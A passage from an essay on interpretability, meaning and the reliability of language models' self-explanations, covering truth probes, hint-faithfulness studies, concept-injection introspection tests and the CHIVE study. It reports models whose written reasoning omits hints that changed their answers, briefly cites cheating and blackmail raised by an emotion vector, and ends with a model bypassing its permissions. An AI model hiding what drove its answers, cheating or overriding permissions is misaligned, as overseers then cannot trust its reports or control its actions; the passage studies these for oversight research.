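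Both answers rely on facts outside the network's present state, either other people's judgments or the history of training, so anyone who gives either one accepts part of Wittgenstein's point. The appeal to history also brings back Quine's problem. Training may have favoured the feature because it tracks the bridge, or because it tracks descriptions and pictures of the bridge. The model encountered the bridge only through those descriptions and pictures, so training couldn't have favoured tracking one over tracking the other.

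### Belief or acceptance?

Friedman and Duede (2026) raise a more practical doubt in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. Researchers often list the features of belief, desire or intention and then look for an internal state that has them. Beliefs, for example, might have to be mostly true, fit together, occur across different topics and guide what the system does. Friedman and Duede think this method is too fragile, because many different states could have the listed features.

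Research on truth shows how easily a probe can pick out the wrong thing. An early probe learned to separate true statements from false ones but failed on sentences containing "not". Later work by Bürger and colleagues offers an explanation. They found one direction that tracks truth in general and another that reverses for negated sentences. A simplified version of the probe's score is

score = τ(g + sp)

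where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, s is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one, and g and p are the strengths of the two directions. For affirmative sentences, the score is τ(g + p), so the probe works perfectly. For negated ones it is τ(g − p), and if p is larger than g, the probe labels every true sentence false.

A probe that passes this test may still track something other than truth, such as what experts believe or what is common knowledge. In most datasets, these are nearly the same as the truth. Researchers can separate common knowledge from truth by including popular misconceptions in the dataset. Expert belief is harder to separate from truth, since researchers usually rely on experts to label the statements.

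Even a state that tracks truth might not be a belief. People sometimes accept something for practical purposes without believing it, as when a builder budgets for the highest estimate. Belief should change with the evidence, while acceptance also depends on what is at stake. To tell which one a model has, researchers could keep the evidence the same and vary the consequences of being wrong. Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse for this distinction. But researchers could run a probe while they vary the stakes, so the main difficulty is designing the right situations. This supports Friedman and Duede's case for testing behaviour in many settings.

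Intention raises the same difficulty. Researchers have found internal vectors that carry a task from a few examples over to a new case. For instance, after seeing "hot, cold" and "big, small", a model can give the opposite of "wet". These vectors can have abstract content, as intentions can. But an intention should also be fairly stable, fit with other intentions and resist reconsideration, and tests on a single kind of task can't show that the vectors have all these properties.

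Friedman and Duede propose combining internal methods with tests of behaviour in many environments. The emotion study partly does this by using the same vectors in choices, blackmail, programming and flattery. It also shows why behaviour alone isn't enough, since desperation could increase cheating without appearing in the text.

### Adding the rest of the world

Chalmers can accept that activations alone don't determine what a model means, because he includes the environment among the known facts. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the environment matters to meaning by imagining Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A person on Earth and an identical twin there could be in the same internal state and still mean different things by "water".

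Suppose a company on each planet trains a language model, and the two models end up with identical weights. If a model's words get their reference from the people who wrote its training text, the two models refer to different liquids. Wittgenstein's seeds are a better comparison here than they were for behaviour, because we can tell which liquid a model's word refers to only from the model's history.

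Chalmers suggests that an interpreter could avoid some of this by using descriptions that depend less on the environment, such as "the clear liquid around here". "Around here" is hard to apply to a model that runs in data centres in several countries. "The liquid that the people who wrote the training text called water" might work better, but that description again depends on the training text.

Training data show whose words the model learned and which distinctions training rewarded. Users provide standards for particular conversations, so "salt" can mean one thing to a cook and another to a chemist. Connections to tools show what the model's words cause. An interpreter who considers all three is no longer studying an isolated system, which answers the complaint that such a system has no meanings. It also follows that nobody can read a model's meanings from its internals alone.

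Quine thought translation would remain indeterminate even given all the physical facts, which would include facts about a model's internals. Internal evidence might show that a model uses the same states for "gavagai" as for counting whole animals. But an interpreter who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit parts" can also reinterpret the states for counting. This may not matter much to engineers if both interpretations predict the same behaviour after every intervention.

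Peter Winch's argument about actions raises a more serious difficulty. An interpreter might list as a fact that a user corrected the model, but to recognize a correction, the interpreter must already understand what the user meant. If the list contains only keystrokes and sounds, the interpreter still has to find the corrections among them. Chalmers admits that it isn't obvious how to specify the facts about the environment. Lewis would presumably interpret the users and the model together, starting from physical facts about all of them, but nobody knows how to do that. Researchers don't have to start from physical facts alone, because they already understand the users.

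Suppose two shops run copies of the same model, and both copies answer the same prompt with "Your refund is approved". One shop has authorised its copy to approve refunds, while the other uses its copy only to train new staff. The activations are identical. A researcher might learn from them that both copies distinguish approving a refund from declining one, but she would have to ask the shop whether a customer is owed money.

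## What models say about themselves

Someone who wants to know why a model approved a refund could also ask the model. Their explanation can then keep the model's answer, correct it or leave it out. Weber warned that people's hidden motives may escape even honest self-analysis, and Taylor held that investigators may correct a person's self-description as long as they make sense of it. Psychologists can check self-descriptions with a method that also works for models. They change one factor in the situation, then see whether the person's behaviour changes and whether she mentions that factor when explaining what she did.

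### Four identical pairs of stockings

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made this check famous in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but from left to right they were chosen by 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of people. If position had made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than 2 per cent of the time.

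Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have affected it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying a theory about what usually influences such choices, which an onlooker could apply just as well, rather than by observing the actual causes. On this view, people name the right cause when it happens to be a plausible one.

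Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that experiments like this ask people for something they can't know. The effect of position shows up only when someone compares many choices, and each shopper made one. Suppose a woman examined the stockings from left to right and thought the last pair felt softest. She was wrong, but that impression may still be why she chose the pair, and its position may be why she had the impression. The experiment therefore shows that people can miss an influence on their reasons, but not that their reasons had no effect.

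Researchers can give a model the same choice again with no memory of its first answer, which Nisbett and Wilson couldn't do with their shoppers. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. In its written reasoning, the model said it chose *Phineas and Ferb* because the show was a big hit. It picked the show in all 30 runs when it was listed first, but in only 4 of 30 when it was listed last. Picking two shows at random would include it about 4.3 times in 30, so the show's fame made little visible difference, at least when it was listed last.

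### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

The mechanism they traced doesn't carry anything. One set of features works out that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is roughly 92. Another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so together the two results pick out 95. The method works whenever

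|rough estimate − true sum| < 5

The last-digit features also work outside arithmetic problems. In a journal citation, the model predicted the year 1995 by effectively adding the volume number, 36, to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues explain the mismatch by how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but it learned to add through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions. This is a general argument about training, not a traced mechanism for the reply about carrying. But it meets Taylor's requirement in outline, because it accounts for both what the model said and what it did.

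The model's reply accurately describes how people do sums at school, and it shows that 95 is the right answer. In the terms of Wittgenstein's *Blue Book*, it describes a route that accepted rules would allow rather than the one the model took. This difference affects which mistakes to expect. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59 but can't make that mistake on 31 + 54, where there is nothing to carry. The traced mechanism could be out by ten on either sum if its rough estimate were bad enough. Anyone explaining the model's errors should therefore correct the self-description, though a pupil can still use it to check the sum.

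Other models add in yet another way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that the models add by a version of the clock method, which a textbook account of carrying wouldn't describe either.

### Hints that go unmentioned

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and it is tempting to read this text as a record of what caused the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They looked at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer once the hint was there, and calculated

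share acknowledged = cases in which the reasoning credits the hint ÷ cases in which the hint changed the answer

When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's written working usually left the hint out. Averaged over six kinds of hint, the working included it in 25 per cent of cases for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

Karvonen and colleagues asked newer models, with written reasoning switched off, to explain their answers afterwards. In one test, the user gave an opinion and the model then judged whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly. In the other, the model answered exam questions that came with cues such as a professor's view. Each test had 150 cases in which the cue strongly changed how often the model gave the matching answer and 150 in which it made little or no difference. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-397B,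 a much larger Alibaba model, credited the cue when explaining its answers.

| Who explained the answer | Opinion mattered | Opinion didn't matter | Exam cue mattered | Exam cue didn't matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| The model after training on explanations | 61% | 31% | 70% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, from the transcript | 100% | 100% | 91% | 36% |

Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model acting as an onlooker, named the user's opinion as the cause every time. Its theory that models tend to agree with their users is a good one, but Claude couldn't use it to tell when a model had done so. Abel's theory about cold people and firewood had the same weakness. Training helped Qwen3.5-397B distinguish cases where the opinion had mattered from cases where it hadn't, though it still credited the opinion in almost a third of the latter. The same training didn't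 help Qwen3-8B do this.

"Why did you answer B?" can also be a request for reasons to think B is correct. A student who copied the answer may still be able to prove it, and her proof would be a good reply to a teacher who wants to know why B is correct. A model that leaves out the hint may be answering that same question. Its reply then isn't false, but it isn't a report of what caused the answer either.

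Written reasoning can leave out important influences even when nobody has planted a hint. One user asked for an alternate history in which US president Woodrow Wilson was the first fascist dictator. Qwen3-8B described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 runs, and in 27 of the 30 its reasoning contained nothing about how to portray him. When Karvonen and colleagues gave the character a fictional name, the peace-seeking description appeared in only 3 runs. What the model had learned about the real Wilson evidently overrode the request, but a reader couldn't have seen this in its reasoning.

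### Detecting a planted concept

Models may still sometimes have access to their own states. To test for this, researchers have to change a state and see whether the model's self-description changes with it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first published in 2025, did this with vectors for 50 words, made in much the same way as the emotion vectors, using prompts such as "Tell me about dust". He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its network, added one of the vectors to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and identified the concept correctly.

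At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials with nothing planted, it never claimed to detect anything, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent.

Lindsey tested whether planting a concept simply makes a model more likely to say yes, by planting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. Yes answers did not increase. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought only as a way to mention the word. With a different prompt that gave it another chance to mention the word, its success rate was 18 per cent, much as before. Random vectors had to be much stronger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

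Most trials still failed. In one, Lindsey planted the concept "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The planted concept shaped this answer even though the model denied detecting it. Even in successful trials, the experiment supports only the model's claim to have detected a concept and its naming of that concept. The model may have made up any further details, such as that a thought felt intrusive or overly intense.

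Later work suggests that detecting a planted concept and identifying it are different abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on large open models. The models often detected that something was wrong without identifying the concept, and instead named common, concrete things such as an apple. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's account fairly well, since the models seem to detect a disturbance and then fill in a likely cause.

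Training affects how well models detect and name planted concepts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that the model detected planted concepts without false alarms across many prompts, and did so best when playing the assistant it had been trained to be. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with only 7 billion parameters learned to name planted concepts that weren't in its training examples. This ability may not extend to states that arise naturally.

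Lindsey requires a self-description to be both accurate and grounded. A grounded description would have been different if the state it describes had been different. In another experiment, he put the unrelated word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model called the word an accident. But when he also inserted "bread" into the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted it as intentional. This answer was grounded in the earlier state but wrong about where the word came from, because Lindsey had written it. MacIntyre's hypnotised man was in a similar position when he explained why he was leaving the room.

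### Does a model explain itself better than another model does?

A model with access to its own states should be better at explaining itself than an outsider with the same evidence. Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. (Belinda Li isn't the Li who studied Othello-GPT.) They used examples to train both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, to predict how Qwen3-8B would respond to two kinds of change. The models had to state whether Qwen3-8B's output would change and, if so, to what.

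| Who predicted Qwen3-8B's response | Removing a hint from an exam question | Swapping activations between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Qwen3-8B was clearly better than Llama-3.1-8B at predicting Qwen3-8B's responses, but only after training. It may have read something about its own states, or it may have answered the exam question itself and checked whether its answer matched the hint. Llama-3.1-8B might get a different answer from Qwen3-8B's, so answering the question would help it less.

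In the post *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li proposes a stricter standard that would address this. Under it, a model has privileged access to itself if it explains itself better than another model could with equal resources and access to the first model's inputs and outputs. With that access, the other model could run the first one on the question instead of guessing its answer.

A second result also suggests that similarity between models helps one describe the other's features. Li and colleagues trained several models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B, and a language model judge scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B's own descriptions scored 76.2, those of Llama-3-8B, an earlier version, scored 77.0, and those of Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. The earlier version thus described the features as well as the model itself did, perhaps because the two encode information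 in much the same way.

The descriptions also drew on the researchers' concepts, because the models had learned from labels made with other interpretability tools. But Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions were sometimes more accurate than those labels. In a test of how well a description predicts when a feature is active, they scored 45.1, compared with 43.3 for the labels.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same pair of models and a much wider range of behaviour. They trained each model on nearly 24,000 examples about itself and, separately, on the same number about the other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. The researchers suggest that the advantage may be fragile, or that it may need more training data to appear on such varied tasks. For now, the evidence supports self-access only on narrow tasks, and some of that may come from a model's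 ability to repeat its own calculations.

### What a model is ready to say

Another way to study self-description is to look for the internal states that a model could put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built a tool for this called the Jacobian lens. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), it measures the effect of an activation on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. In outline, it estimates

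Jᵢⱼ = average of ∂yᵢ/∂hⱼ

where hⱼ is an activation, yᵢ is the score of a possible output, and the derivative says how much yᵢ would change after a tiny change in hⱼ. Activations that would tend to make the model say "France" at some point therefore count as a representation of France, even if the model doesn't say it this time. The researchers call the whole set of these representations the J-space.

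According to Anthropic's summary, a model that has "France" in its J-space can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When a model solves a problem without writing out the intermediate steps, the J-space also carries those steps. But most of what the model does, such as producing grammatical sentences or recalling simple facts, doesn't depend on the J-space. When the researchers blocked it, the model could still hold a normal conversation but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

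The comparison is with the global workspace theory of the human brain, which holds that people can report only the small part of their mental processing that reaches a shared workspace. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, corresponded with the researchers behind the Anthropic report. Their paper, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describes how the report changed during that correspondence, partly in response to their questions.

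Models' ability to report what is in the J-space is expected, because the lens selects representations by their effect on what the model would say. The same representations also carry silent reasoning, which is a real finding because the definition doesn't guarantee it. Some reports can therefore concern states that help produce an answer. If the features that add 36 and 59 lie outside the J-space, that would help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method, since it would have had nothing else to report.

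The lens is used to find what a model is ready to output, so it seems better suited to concepts that already have words. It may miss an unfamiliar machine concept, such as those researchers extracted from AlphaZero, even if the model relies on it.

### Reading transcripts and reading activations

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) to find out why models do unexpected things. The system runs a model 30 times on each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real users, and an AI agent picks out odd behaviour. The agent then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

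One case involved a computer function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. Given 10 and 2, it returns a number from 2 to 11, but Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the range as 2 to 9. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". With the names "upper" and "lower", it was wrong about 57 per cent of the time. The explanation that the names "max" and "min" misled the model meets both of Weber's requirements.

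The researchers then asked whether tools that read activations help predict such results. A predictor saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. Some predictors could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), or a natural-language autoencoder (trained to describe activations in words). The scores below give the probability that a predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

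| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini 3.1 Pro's predictions clearly worse. Karvonen and colleagues got the same result with a different target model, with more tool calls, and without the filters they had used to select clear cases.

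The tools' output usually described both the part of the prompt that an edit would change and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated the causal link for only 3. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30 per cent of those that didn't, but they gave the predictor almost no information beyond what it could learn from the transcript.

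### Does the result favour interpretation?

A supporter of interpretive explanation could point out that the best predictions came from reading what the user and the model had written, without access to the mechanism. Someone who knows what "max" usually means can guess why Gemma went wrong. This is some evidence that participants' concepts are useful in practice.

But the tools' outputs are interpretations too, since they put activations into words. In one case, a user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder produced descriptions about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the predictor that used them gave the plausible but wrong explanation that Gemma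 had thought of a well-known name. The predictor that had only the transcript identified the default setting and gave the better answer.

CHIVE compared two kinds of reading and checked the predictions from both by intervening on the prompt. The researchers didn't let predictors intervene on activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The study therefore doesn't test the interventions that supported the findings about Othello-GPT or the "desperate" vector.

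The choice of cases may also favour readers. An AI agent devised every edit and described it in words, so a cause that nobody could express as a change to the prompt could not appear. The predictors were also language models, and they may have done well partly because they would have reacted to the prompt in similar ways. A human reader might do worse.

Training on experimental results could also produce better predictions than reading a transcript. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on the outcomes of earlier edits to their own prompts. On the selected cases, the trained models predicted outcomes about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the transcript. On cases with vaguer causes, they did slightly better, scoring 0.848 and 0.852 against Opus 4.8's 0.822 and 0.811.

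The models' own explanations were less useful. The researchers gave five other models a transcript and the target model's explanation of its behaviour. Before training, these explanations didn't improve predictions. After training, they helped weaker models but misled stronger ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Mayne and colleagues had reported a more positive result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), but they studied decisions based on tables of data, where fewer causes are possible.

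Reasoning that a model writes before answering may be more useful to a reader than an explanation it gives afterwards. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning, predictors that saw only the transcript scored 0.87, compared with 0.81 without the reasoning, though the two sets of behaviour differed. One likely reason is that the model reads its reasoning as it continues, so the reasoning can affect the answer, while a later explanation can't.

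Developers often use activation-reading tools to support claims about what a model believed, rather than to predict the effects of edits. In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a claim that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. The claim is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them without that belief. A tool might find the concept of legitimacy in the activations, but to test whether the model's behavior depended on the belief, developers would have to tell the model plainly that the bypass is forbidden and see whether it still goes ahead.
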